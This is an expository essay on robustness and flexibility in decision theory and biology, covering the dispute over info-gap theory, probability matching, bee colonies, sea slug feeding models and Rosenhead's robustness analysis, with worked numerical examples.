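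Robust optimisation includes the worst case in the problem from the start. In *Robust decision making in the face of severe uncertainty*, the applied mathematician Moshe Sniedovich explains it with the problem of finding the shortest path through a network. In the robust version, each link has a range of possible lengths instead of a single known length.

For example, a motorway might take 30 to 60 minutes and a back road 40 to 45. The back road has the better worst case. If a driver has an appointment in 50 minutes, only the back road is certain to get them there on time. If the appointment is in 42 minutes, neither road is certain to be fast enough, so the driver has to settle for one that is fast enough under many conditions.

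Some experts doubt that robustness adds anything to the idea of optimality across many environments. Sniedovich quotes a committee that reviewed a US government report on climate decisions in 2007. The committee wrote that one could plausibly argue that there is "no meaningful distinction from usual optimality analysis", and that the report's idea of robustness came from a poorly defined utility function.

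That goes too far, because the bird that lays two eggs is optimal on average across environments with and without predators but isn't robust to predators. An optimality criterion can include robustness, but an ordinary average often doesn't.

Identifying optimality across many environments requires the same kind of variation in the evidence as identifying robustness. A record from mild weather shows that A beats B in mild weather, but not which performs better on average over the year. The claim that a static environment can be enough to demonstrate optimality therefore applies only to local optimality.

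### When nobody knows the probabilities

Calculating an average requires probabilities, but rough ones are often enough. A buyer who is sure that the weather will be mild more than 80% of the time can choose A on average performance without knowing the exact figure. But if one reasonable forecast gives 55% and another gives 70%, average performance doesn't settle the choice.

Wald's theorem doesn't help this buyer choose, because it guarantees only that some probabilities would justify each sensible choice. Worst-case methods need no probabilities, but the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf, whom Sniedovich quotes, argue that these methods suit uncertainty close to a trusted baseline. When the possibilities range more widely, Brock and Durlauf think one has to use probabilities, because otherwise implausible models may determine the policy.

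Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer, proposed another approach that needs no probabilities. *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2000) argues that in many situations there is too little information for a probabilistic analysis, and that some people are unable or unwilling to do one. His method starts from a best estimate *ṽ* of an unknown quantity and surrounds it with nested sets *C*(α, *ṽ*) that grow with α. He calls this an information-gap, or info-gap, model.

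If *R*(*q*, *v*) is the reward from action *q* when the unknown quantity is *v*, and *r* is the smallest acceptable reward, the robustness of *q* is

α̂(*q*, *r*) = the largest α for which *R*(*q*, *v*) ≥ *r* for every *v* in *C*(α, *ṽ*)

The decision maker chooses the action with the highest α̂. Ben-Haim presents this as a version of satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for looking for a good enough outcome instead of the best one.

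One of his examples is a manufacturer who knows the selling price but is unsure of the cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each item sells for €10. The estimated cost per item is €6 for a run of 100 and €7 for a run of 200, so the expected profits are €400 and €600. The table shows how much the cost per item could exceed its estimate before profit fell below the required amount.

| Profit demanded | Run of 100 | Run of 200 |
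|---|---|---|
| €100 | €3.00 | €2.50 |
| €200 | €2.00 | €2.00 |
| €300 | €1.00 | €1.50 |

Someone who would be content with €100 should make 100 items, and someone who needs €300 should make 200. Someone maximising expected profit would always make 200. In both columns, robustness falls as the required profit rises. Ben-Haim proved that this trade-off holds for info-gap models when the reward varies smoothly enough, and called the result a gambler's theorem.

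Ben-Haim also measured opportunity, as the smallest error in the estimate that could bring a windfall. For a profit of €800, the cost would have to fall €4 below the estimate in the smaller run but only €1 in the larger one. A manufacturer who demands €100 therefore gives up some opportunity by choosing the smaller, more robust run. He found that robustness and opportunity often conflict, but not always.

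### The dispute over info-gap

In 2010, Ben-Haim, Cliff Dacso and the psychologist Barry Schwartz proposed "robust satisficing" as a standard of rational choice for situations where nobody can meaningfully specify probabilities. Under this standard, a person decides what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances.

Sniedovich, who ran what he called a campaign against info-gap theory, attacked the proposal in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010). His main objection is that info-gap measures how far one can move from the estimate before the first failure and ignores everything beyond that point, so it doesn't look for the widest set of circumstances.

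A simplified version of one of his examples shows the difference. Suppose an unknown number *u* could be anything, and the best estimate is 0. Option X works for every *u* except those between 1 and 2. Option Y works only when *u* is between −1.5 and 1.5. Info-gap gives X a robustness of 1 and Y a robustness of 1.5, so it recommends Y, although Y fails for almost all the values of *u* for which X works.

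If the estimate is good, Y may well be the right choice, since *u* is more likely to be 1.2 than 50. But Ben-Haim recommends the method for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be little better than a guess. If the estimate had been 10, info-gap would have given X a robustness of 8 and Y a robustness of 0.

Sniedovich also denies that the method is new. Mathematicians have used the distance to the first failure since about 1960 under the name "radius of stability", and he shows that info-gap is a special case of Wald's maximin. In the maximin version, the decision maker chooses both *q* and α, and nature then chooses any *v* in *C*(α, *ṽ*). The decision maker receives α if the reward is still at least *r*, and zero otherwise. The largest α that the decision maker can guarantee is the info-gap robustness of the best action. Schwartz and his co-authors had described minimax, the same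 idea stated in terms of losses, as related to their approach. Sniedovich replied that their approach was descended from maximin.

He also complains that the proposal takes the "good enough" outcome as given, when the hard part is balancing a better outcome against more robustness. Ben-Haim's 2000 paper already contains an answer, which is to let the decision maker look at how α̂ changes with *r* before deciding. The manufacturer might see, for instance, that demanding €100 less profit leaves room for another euro of cost per item in the smaller run.

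Someone might still prefer info-gap to ordinary worst-case analysis (maximin), even if one is a special case of the other. Info-gap is useful when people know what reward they need but not how large the error could be. Maximin requires a list of everything that could happen and returns a guaranteed reward, whereas info-gap requires an acceptable reward and returns the largest error under which a decision still achieves it.

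But this doesn't answer the objection about the estimate. The method seems reasonable for finding how wrong a fairly trustworthy estimate could be before a plan fails. It is a poor way to compare plans when the truth may be far from the estimate, because it doesn't count any success beyond the first failure.

Neither side of the dispute formally separates robustness from optimality, since info-gap also maximises something. Ben-Haim changes the quantity to maximise from reward to tolerable error. Whether tolerable error should be the criterion depends on what the decision maker needs and can't be determined mathematically.

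### Explaining poor performance by robustness elsewhere

One can defend almost any behaviour as optimal if one is free to choose the criterion. A common defence is that an animal does poorly in its current environment because its behaviour makes it robust in others.

Sometimes the explanation is right. In the seed example, about half of all three-year periods have only good years. Over such a period, a plant that germinates every seed multiplies by 1,000, while one that germinates 7/9 of its seeds multiplies by only 512. An observer who saw only those three years would think the hedging plant was making a mistake.

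Researchers have offered explanations like this for a well-known puzzle about human choice. Suppose one of two lamps lights up at random on each round, the left one 70% of the time and the right one 30%, and a person has to guess which will be next. Always guessing left is correct 70% of the time. Many people guess left about 70% of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. Their guesses are correct only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

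Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, simulated the evolution of artificial animals whose success depended on predicting the next item in a repeating sequence. Animals with enough neural capacity learned the patterns. When later given sequences with no repeating pattern, these animals matched probabilities and did worse than simpler ones that always guessed the more common item. In this account, probability matching is a side effect of the ability to learn patterns, which is useful in more orderly environments.

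*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* derives probability matching in a different way, from its effect on reproduction. A simple case shows how this can work. Animals nest either in a valley or on a ridge. In 70% of years only the valley nests survive, in the other 30% only the ridge nests do, and each surviving nest produces three young. If a share *g* nests in the valley, the long-run growth rate is

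0.7 ln(3*g*) + 0.3 ln(3(1 − *g*))

which is highest at *g* = 0.7. A lineage whose members choose the valley 70% of the time grows by about 63% a year, while one that always chooses the valley dies out in the first year that floods it.

Both accounts fit the 58%, so the guessing experiment can't show which is right. If matching comes from looking for patterns, people who match should do better than others when a sequence contains a pattern, and should match less once they are convinced there is none. If matching evolved as a hedge, the species' past should have contained large risks that struck many relatives at once.

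A robustness explanation also needs figures for how often the perturbation occurred. Suppose a biologist finds birds that lay one egg where predators are present half the time, at random. These birds raise 0.15 fewer young per nest than they would with two eggs. To claim that laying one egg evolved as protection against predators, the biologist has to show that predators used to be present more than 59% of the time, or that they came to all nests together in more than 32% of years. If neither was true, the calculation doesn't support the explanation.

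The most direct test is to put the animals in the other environment and see whether they do better there than animals without the supposedly robust behaviour. Even if they do, there may be another explanation. Gluck and colleagues point out that populations tend to be overfitted to the recent past. Just after an El Niño, a population is better adapted to another El Niño, although the next year will probably be normal. Its members would look suboptimal in a normal year and do well in an El Niño, just as a robustness explanation predicts. To distinguish overfitting from robustness, a researcher could follow the population through many normal years in a row, because overfitting should fade faster than a mechanism that performs reasonably well in both kinds of year.

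*The variability of evolvability* compares simulated populations of gene networks evolving in static and changing environments. Most populations in static environments climbed to the nearest narrow fitness peak and stayed there. Those in changing environments tended to find wider peaks, where mutations did less harm, but their maximum fitness was not consistently higher or lower.

These populations became more robust to mutation because their environment varied. A trait that protects against one perturbation may therefore have evolved because of another, so showing that the trait is useful now doesn't establish why it evolved. *Evolutionary dynamics, evolutionary forces, and robustness* notes that robustness is widely believed to help organisms survive and reproduce in nature, but that this is difficult to demonstrate.

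In psychology, *On Robustness* proposes judging human rationality by optimality, efficient use of limited mental resources, and robustness to errors in a model's parameters. One could combine these three standards by averaging performance over the likely errors and subtracting a penalty for the mental resources used. Reporting them separately lets a critic see which standard a researcher is using to excuse a poor score on another.

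### Low regret in every environment

A system can perform well on average and still do badly in some environments. A stricter standard is low regret in every environment, where regret is the gap between the system's performance and the best performance possible there. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent meeting this standard across a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment (a model of what affects what), which becomes exact as regret falls to zero. Their proof assumes that the agent knows what has changed and that its decisions don't affect the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose decisions do affect it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General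 agents contain world models*, found that competence at many multi-step goals in a single environment also requires a predictive model, although an agent can be optimal at purely immediate goals without one. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, covered agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, showed that low average regret over a suitable set of tasks is enough to require a predictive model. An agent that isn't told which environment it is in has to work this out from experience. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, proved that such an agent's memory must differ between environments that require different actions in the same situation. All these results depend on how broadly competent the agent is. Nayebi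 notes that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test, and *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that real general agents have reliable models of only parts of their world.

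## Flexibility and its relation to robustness

An agent that has to find out which environment it is in, and then act differently there, needs to be flexible. People use that word in at least three ways:

- A system is flexible if it can do many different things, like a Swiss army knife.
- A system is flexible if it changes what it does to suit conditions. A thermostat has only two behaviours, turning the heating on and turning it off, but it switches between them all day.
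- A decision is flexible if it leaves good options open, like a hotel booking with free cancellation.

*The Elements of Flexibility for Task-Performing Systems* (Mayer, Dal Piccol Sotto and Garcke, 2022) combines the first two. It defines a flexible system as one that can cope with a diversity of tasks and easily adapt from one task to a related one. Some of its examples come from factories. An assembly line performs a few similar processes in a fixed order. A job shop groups general-purpose machines by function and sends each workpiece to whichever ones it needs. The job shop can make more kinds of product, but it is less efficient and usually requires highly skilled workers.

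Gluck and colleagues describe flexibility as "adapting to prevailing conditions", which is what the thermostat does. They also write that it may be possible to demonstrate flexibility in a static environment, where there are no new conditions to adapt to.

### What a static environment can reveal about flexibility

A static environment can show that a system has many possible behaviours. A mechanic could run engine D through its cold, mild and hot settings in a garage at 20 °C and learn that D has all three. The mechanic's instructions may count as a change in conditions, but the temperature, which the settings are meant to handle, stays the same. So it is plausible that flexibility can be identified in a static environment if flexibility means a large repertoire. The mechanic still wouldn't know whether D switches to its cold setting when it gets cold.

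Let *p*(*e*) be the policy that a system adopts in environment *e*. Someone who observes the system only in *e*₀ sees only *p*(*e*₀). Suppose the mechanic takes an engine just like D and welds its controls in the mild position. In mild weather both engines use the same setting and score 9, so no record of their settings or performance in mild weather could distinguish them. If flexibility means changing policy to suit conditions, then policy observed in one static environment doesn't identify it, just as performance in one static environment doesn't identify robustness.

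A forager can learn while its environment stays the same, but showing that it has learned still requires a perturbation. Suppose a forager arrives where *e* = 2 with its policy at *p* = 8, and over several weeks moves to *p* = 4, which works best there. A forager whose *p* falls to 4 with age, whatever the environment, would show the same change. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could raise foragers in a different environment, or push *p* away from 4 and see whether it returns.

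Gluck and colleagues might have meant an environment that is regular but not completely unchanging. In a laboratory, for example, a red light might always mean food on the left and a green light food on the right. An animal that goes to the correct side each time is responding flexibly. It also keeps finding food when the light changes, so the same trials show that its feeding is robust to that change. On this reading, the claim about flexibility holds, but some robustness can be observed in a regular environment too.

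Flexibility and robustness therefore differ less than the 2012 chapter suggests. Identifying either one usually requires varied conditions, and the main difference is what an observer has to measure. From performance scores in all three kinds of weather, an observer can tell that B and D are equally steady, but not that only D adjusts. A record of D's settings would let the observer see it adjust, though not whether the adjustments work.

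Some definitions remove even this difference. Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, suggest that a cognitive system is flexible if it maintains performance over a broad range of inputs, including new ones. This definition would make engine B flexible, although B never changes what it does. Del Giudice and Crespi separate flexibility from robustness by the kind of change involved. A flexible system handles unusual inputs that it should accept, while a robust one withstands noise and damage.

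Often nobody can tell in advance which kind of change has occurred. Del Giudice and Crespi imagine two military systems that recognise aircraft from pictures. One matches every picture to a fixed list of models, while the other can add new models to its list. The second could discover a secret aircraft, but it could also mistake a familiar aircraft seen from an odd angle for a new model.

### What adjusting gains and costs

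Flexibility can make a system robust by letting it use a different policy in each environment. If *f*(*p*, *e*) is again performance and the equipment for adjusting costs *c* everywhere, a system that always picks the best policy scores

*F*(*e*) = max *f*(*p*, *e*) − *c*

where the maximum is over all available policies. *F* need not be flat. If there is no prey at all, every foraging policy fails, and being able to switch between them doesn't help.

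Engine D scores 9 in all weather. Engine C scores 10 in mild weather and 8 otherwise, so if mild weather has probability *m*, it averages 8 + 2*m*. D has the higher average only if mild weather occurs less than half the time. If adjusting lowered D's score by *c* points instead of 1, D would average 10 − *c*, which is higher than C's average only when *m* < 1 − *c*/2. If *c* were 2 or more, D would never average more than C.

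This assumes that D detects the weather immediately and without error. Suppose instead that D takes a day to detect a change and scores only 1 while on the wrong setting. If all three kinds of weather are equally common and each spell lasts *N* days, D averages 9 − 8/*N*. That beats C's 8⅔ only if spells last more than 24 days.

Suppose instead that D notices changes at once but misreads the weather on a share *r* of days, so it averages 9 − 8*r*. It does worse than C when *r* is above about 4%, and worse than B, which has no thermometer, when *r* is above 25%.

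Gluck and colleagues call sampling and estimation error the two statistical costs of flexibility. Reducing one often increases the other. Suppose a controller has to identify which of two states it is in from daily readings, each of which has a 10% chance of being wrong. It stays on the wrong setting while it takes readings, then follows the majority for the rest of the spell. It chooses wrongly 10% of the time with one reading, 2.8% with three, and 0.9% with five. The table gives the average share of days on the wrong setting.

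| Length of each spell | One reading | Three readings | Five readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 19% | 32% | 50% |
| 30 days | 13.0% | 12.5% | 17.4% |
| 300 days | 10.3% | 3.8% | 2.5% |

When conditions change often, a quick guess is better than a careful one. Insect colonies also have to trade off speed and accuracy when they choose a new nest. Scouts that find a possible site try to recruit others to it, and the colony adopts a site once the number of insects supporting it reaches a threshold. Gluck and colleagues explain that a low threshold gives a fast decision but makes the colony less likely to choose the best site, so a high threshold is better when there is no hurry.

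Information about which environments are likely reduces these drawbacks, because the system needs fewer readings. For example, an engine controller that has access to the date can reasonably rely on a single cold reading in January.

The third disadvantage of flexibility is that it requires more complex mechanisms. Del Giudice and Crespi describe two ways of learning from rewards. A "model-free" learner only tracks which response has worked best in each situation. A "model-based" learner also represents the state of the world and the likely consequences of its choices. If one of those consequences changes, the model-based learner can update just that part of its model and immediately behave differently, but it is slower and requires much more memory and computation.

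Specialising can also reduce flexibility. London taxi drivers have to learn a detailed map of the city, while bus drivers follow fixed routes. In a 2006 study that Del Giudice and Crespi cite, taxi drivers did worse than bus drivers at learning new spatial information. The study compared people who already had these jobs, so the difference might have existed before their training.

Sometimes a system can't rely on adjusting to new conditions. Pagliuca and Nolfi (2018), in *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*, reserve "robust" for systems that work in new conditions immediately, without having to adapt. They argue that this is the only option when the environment changes too fast, when the system can't monitor it closely enough, or when adapting takes too long. Gluck and colleagues suggest that animals have inborn responses such as fleeing and freezing for a similar reason, since an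 animal that had to learn from experience how to react to a predator might not survive the first encounter.

People can also avoid the need for flexibility by changing the environment. Mayer and colleagues quote Herbert Simon's observation that mechanisation has more often replaced rough terrain with a smooth environment than imitated human flexibility. For example, building a motorway allows a car to travel with less flexibility than a horse needs on a hillside.

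### Robust without adjusting, and worse for adjusting

Engine B shows that a system can be steady without being flexible. The human liver is a partial example from biology. According to Gluck and colleagues, it has much more capacity than ordinary maintenance requires, so it can tolerate some loss without doing anything new. The example is only partial because the liver can also regrow lost tissue.

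Lyttle, Gill and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness, flexibility, and sensitivity in a multifunctional motor control model*, compare a centipede with a cockroach. A centipede that loses a leg can keep the same gait and becomes only slightly slower and less efficient. A cockroach that loses a leg can also keep walking, but only by adopting a new gait. Lyttle and colleagues call the centipede robust and the cockroach flexible. If the function is walking, however, both animals are robust to losing a leg, the cockroach because it is flexible. The work they cite for the centipede tested a small robot modelled on one.

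Adjusting can also make things worse. Tit-for-tat copies its partner's last move, so it retaliates against accidental defections as well as deliberate ones. As a result, pairs that use it lose more from accidents than pairs that always cooperate.

Lyttle and colleagues would probably not call this flexibility, because they count a change of strategy as flexible only if it improves performance. They use "sensitivity" for a strong response to a change, whether or not the response helps. The distinction is useful, but it means that an observer who sees a response must also know how well the system would have done without it before calling it flexible.

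### Flexible bees in a robust colony

Whether a system counts as flexible also depends on the level of description. Engine D changes its settings, but the rule that links settings to temperature never changes. Similarly, tit-for-tat's moves vary while its rule stays the same.

Honeybees show how flexible behaviour in individuals can produce a steady outcome for the colony. Young workers usually build cells and feed larvae inside the hive, and older ones collect nectar and pollen outside. The colony works best with a certain ratio of indoor to outdoor workers. Gluck and colleagues report that if many outdoor workers die, younger bees develop faster and take over their tasks. If the colony loses many young bees, older ones go back to building the nest.

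When two workers meet, they exchange hormones that affect how workers develop. How often bees of different ages and jobs meet therefore influences how many bees do each job, without any bee directing them.

Suppose a colony has 700 indoor and 300 outdoor workers, and 200 of the outdoor workers die. If nobody changed jobs, the colony would have two-thirds fewer outdoor workers. If 140 indoor workers move outside, the colony has 560 indoor and 240 outdoor workers, which restores the ratio of seven to three. Both kinds of work are then 20% below their original levels. The colony has kept its ratio of workers but not its size, so anyone who calls it robust has to specify which of the two matters.

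The bees are also a real example of flexibility that would go unnoticed under constant conditions. In an undisturbed hive, workers move from indoor to outdoor tasks as they get older, just as they would if each bee followed a fixed timetable. Their behaviour differs from a fixed timetable only when the colony loses an unusual number of workers of one kind.

Gluck and colleagues ask whether flexible behaviour might weaken natural selection on an animal by keeping its reproductive success steady. Short-term robustness could then reduce the long-term capacity to evolve. Lyttle and colleagues similarly suggest that strong internal regulation might slow evolution by reducing the differences between individuals. But they also cite Lesne's view that each level can support the next. Adaptable cells can help make an organism robust, and robust organisms can help make a population adaptable.

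### Choosing between strategies

Walsh and Gluck (2015), in *Mechanisms for Robust Cognition*, treat adaptability as one of three ways a mind can be robust, alongside control and redundancy. They surveyed the psychological literature for evidence of all three, then simulated each in a different area. They simulated adaptability in strategy selection, where a person chooses among several methods for solving a problem.

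A hypothetical example shows how choosing between strategies can help. Suppose half of all problems can be solved easily from a single clue. Method X is right on 80% of these and 60% of the others, while method Y is right on 70% of both. Either method alone is right 70% of the time. Someone who always chooses the better method for each kind of problem is right 75% of the time. If they recognise the kind of problem only 60% of the time, their accuracy falls to 71%. If they guess, it falls to 70%, the same as using either method alone.

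Lyttle and colleagues studied a more physical kind of switching by simulating how the sea slug *Aplysia californica* eats seaweed. A grasper in the slug's mouth moves forward, closes on the seaweed and pulls it in. Three groups of neurons drive this cycle by becoming active in turn.

The simulated slug has two stable rhythms. In the sensory-driven rhythm, signals about the grasper's position can delay the neurons until the muscles catch up. In the centrally driven rhythm, the neurons keep cycling almost regardless of where the grasper is.

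The performance criterion was the slug's intake rate, the length of seaweed it pulled in per cycle divided by the cycle's duration. When the researchers increased the load on the seaweed by 40%, the slug in the sensory-driven rhythm pulled longer and harder. It took in 4% more seaweed per cycle, but each cycle lasted 5% longer, so its intake rate fell by only about 1% (1.04/1.05 ≈ 0.99).

To compare the two rhythms fairly, the researchers tuned the centrally driven one until both performed about equally well without a load. They then varied the load at random. The slug took in 0.75 lengths of seaweed per second with the sensory-driven rhythm and 0.47 with the centrally driven one, a difference that could not have been predicted from performance without a load. However, the sensory-driven rhythm was less robust to changes in how the neurons use position signals. When the researchers changed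 these settings by up to 10%, its performance changed much more than that of the centrally driven rhythm.

In the final task, the slug first had to catch seaweed, with a one in ten chance each time the grasper closed, and then swallow it. The fast, centrally driven rhythm is better for catching because it allows more attempts. The sensory-driven rhythm is better for swallowing because it copes with the load. The slug ate most when its neurons were moderately excitable, which let it switch to the sensory-driven rhythm when it caught the seaweed and switch back after swallowing. With less excitable neurons, it stayed in the sensory-driven rhythm and bit slowly, and with more excitable neurons, it stayed in the centrally driven rhythm and failed to swallow.

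The ability to switch was itself rather fragile at first. When the pull of the seaweed was the only trigger, switching required carefully chosen parameters. The researchers made it more reliable by adding a separate signal for whether seaweed was in the mouth.

Lyttle and colleagues call the overall result "robustness through flexibility". The result comes from a model, but there is some evidence that living slugs also change strategy. In earlier experiments on a related species, the animals waited longer between swallows under low to moderate loads, and cut or released the seaweed under high loads.

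### When "robustness" means keeping options open

Operational researchers, who use mathematics to help organisations make decisions, have a measure called robustness that is closer to flexibility. It began with the problem of a company that plans to build several factories over many years. The plan that looks best today may turn out badly, but the company can't undo the first steps. *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions* (Gupta and Rosenhead, 1968) therefore recommended first steps that keep as many good plans open as possible. Gupta and Rosenhead developed the idea with Martin Elton in *Robustness and Optimality as Criteria for Strategic Decisions* (*Journal of the Operational Research Society*, 23(4), 1972).

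Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, defines the robustness of a first decision *d* as

*n*(*S*_*d*)/*n*(*S*)

where *n*(*S*) is the number of acceptable final plans and *n*(*S*_*d*) is the number of them that are still possible after *d*. He calls this "an operational measure of the flexibility which that commitment will leave".

Suppose a company will build two factories, one now and one in five years, and has four possible sites. The table gives the forecast annual profit for each pair of sites.

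| Pair of sites | Profit (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Harbour and Hilltop | 12 |
| Junction and Riverside | 10 |
| Harbour and Junction | 9 |
| Junction and Hilltop | 8 |
| Hilltop and Riverside | 6 |
| Harbour and Riverside | 5 |

If the company requires at least €8 million, four plans are acceptable. Three of them include Junction, so building there first has a robustness of 0.75. Harbour and Hilltop each score 0.5, and Riverside scores 0.25. Junction therefore scores highest on Rosenhead's measure, even though the most profitable plan is Harbour and Hilltop. Someone who trusted the forecast would begin with one of those two.

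These scores come from a single forecast, without any change in conditions, so the claim that robustness can be identified only under perturbation is false for robustness in Rosenhead's sense. A first decision can also be robust in his sense but fragile in the sense of the 2012 chapter. For example, if Junction is on a flood plain, one flood could ruin three of the four acceptable plans. Gluck and colleagues cite the 1972 paper as an example of setting robustness against optimality, but don't mention that it uses "robustness" differently.

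Flexibility and robustness are connected because keeping options open is useful mainly when the forecast may be wrong. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Robustness Analysis* explains that planners can repeat the count of open options for several possible futures, and that the scores indicate the "relative flexibility of alternatives". Wong and Rosenhead (2000) revised the definition and proposed new scores in *A rigorous definition of Robustness Analysis*.

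One weakness of simple counting is that scores can change even when nothing important about the sites does. If the planners list the Junction and Riverside plan three times, with three different warehouse layouts, there are six acceptable plans, and Junction's score rises from 0.75 to 0.83 while Harbour's falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

The scores also depend on what counts as acceptable. In *Reply to Comment by C. B. Chapman*, M. Benham discusses a manager who settles for anything within 5% of the optimum because finding the exact optimum would cost too much. Benham thought it "a ticklish point" whether to call such a manager an optimiser. If the company applied the same 5% rule, only the €12 million plan would qualify, so Harbour and Hilltop would score 1 and Junction 0, which reverses the recommendation.

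The 1973 comment on the 1972 paper, *Robustness and Optimality as Criteria for Decisions*, describes robustness as a "supplementary criterion" for the first decision in a sequence. It restates the problem in the usual notation for decisions under uncertainty, where *e* is a possible future environment, *s* is a complete sequence of decisions, *m*(*s*, *e*) is the performance of *s* in *e*, and *d*(*s*) is the first decision in *s*.

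This notation includes what the count leaves out, which is how well each plan would do in each future. If the company will know *e* before it chooses the second site, and π(*e*) is the probability of *e*, the average value of a first decision *d* is

Σ π(*e*) × max *m*(*s*, *e*)

where the maximum is over all sequences that begin with *d*.

Suppose the forecast is right with probability *q*, and otherwise a new tariff cuts profits. If the forecast is right, the best plan starting with Harbour earns €12 million a year and the best starting with Junction earns €10 million. Under the tariff, they earn €4 million and €7 million. On average, the Harbour plan earns 4 + 8*q* million euros a year and the Junction plan earns 7 + 3*q* million, so Junction is the better first site if *q* is below 60%.

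By starting with Junction, the company therefore gives up €2 million a year if the forecast is right and gains €3 million a year if the forecast is wrong. Rosenhead's ratio doesn't include either figure. The ratio is easier to use when nobody can estimate *q* or the profits under a tariff, but then it can't show whether the extra options are worth what the company gives up for them.
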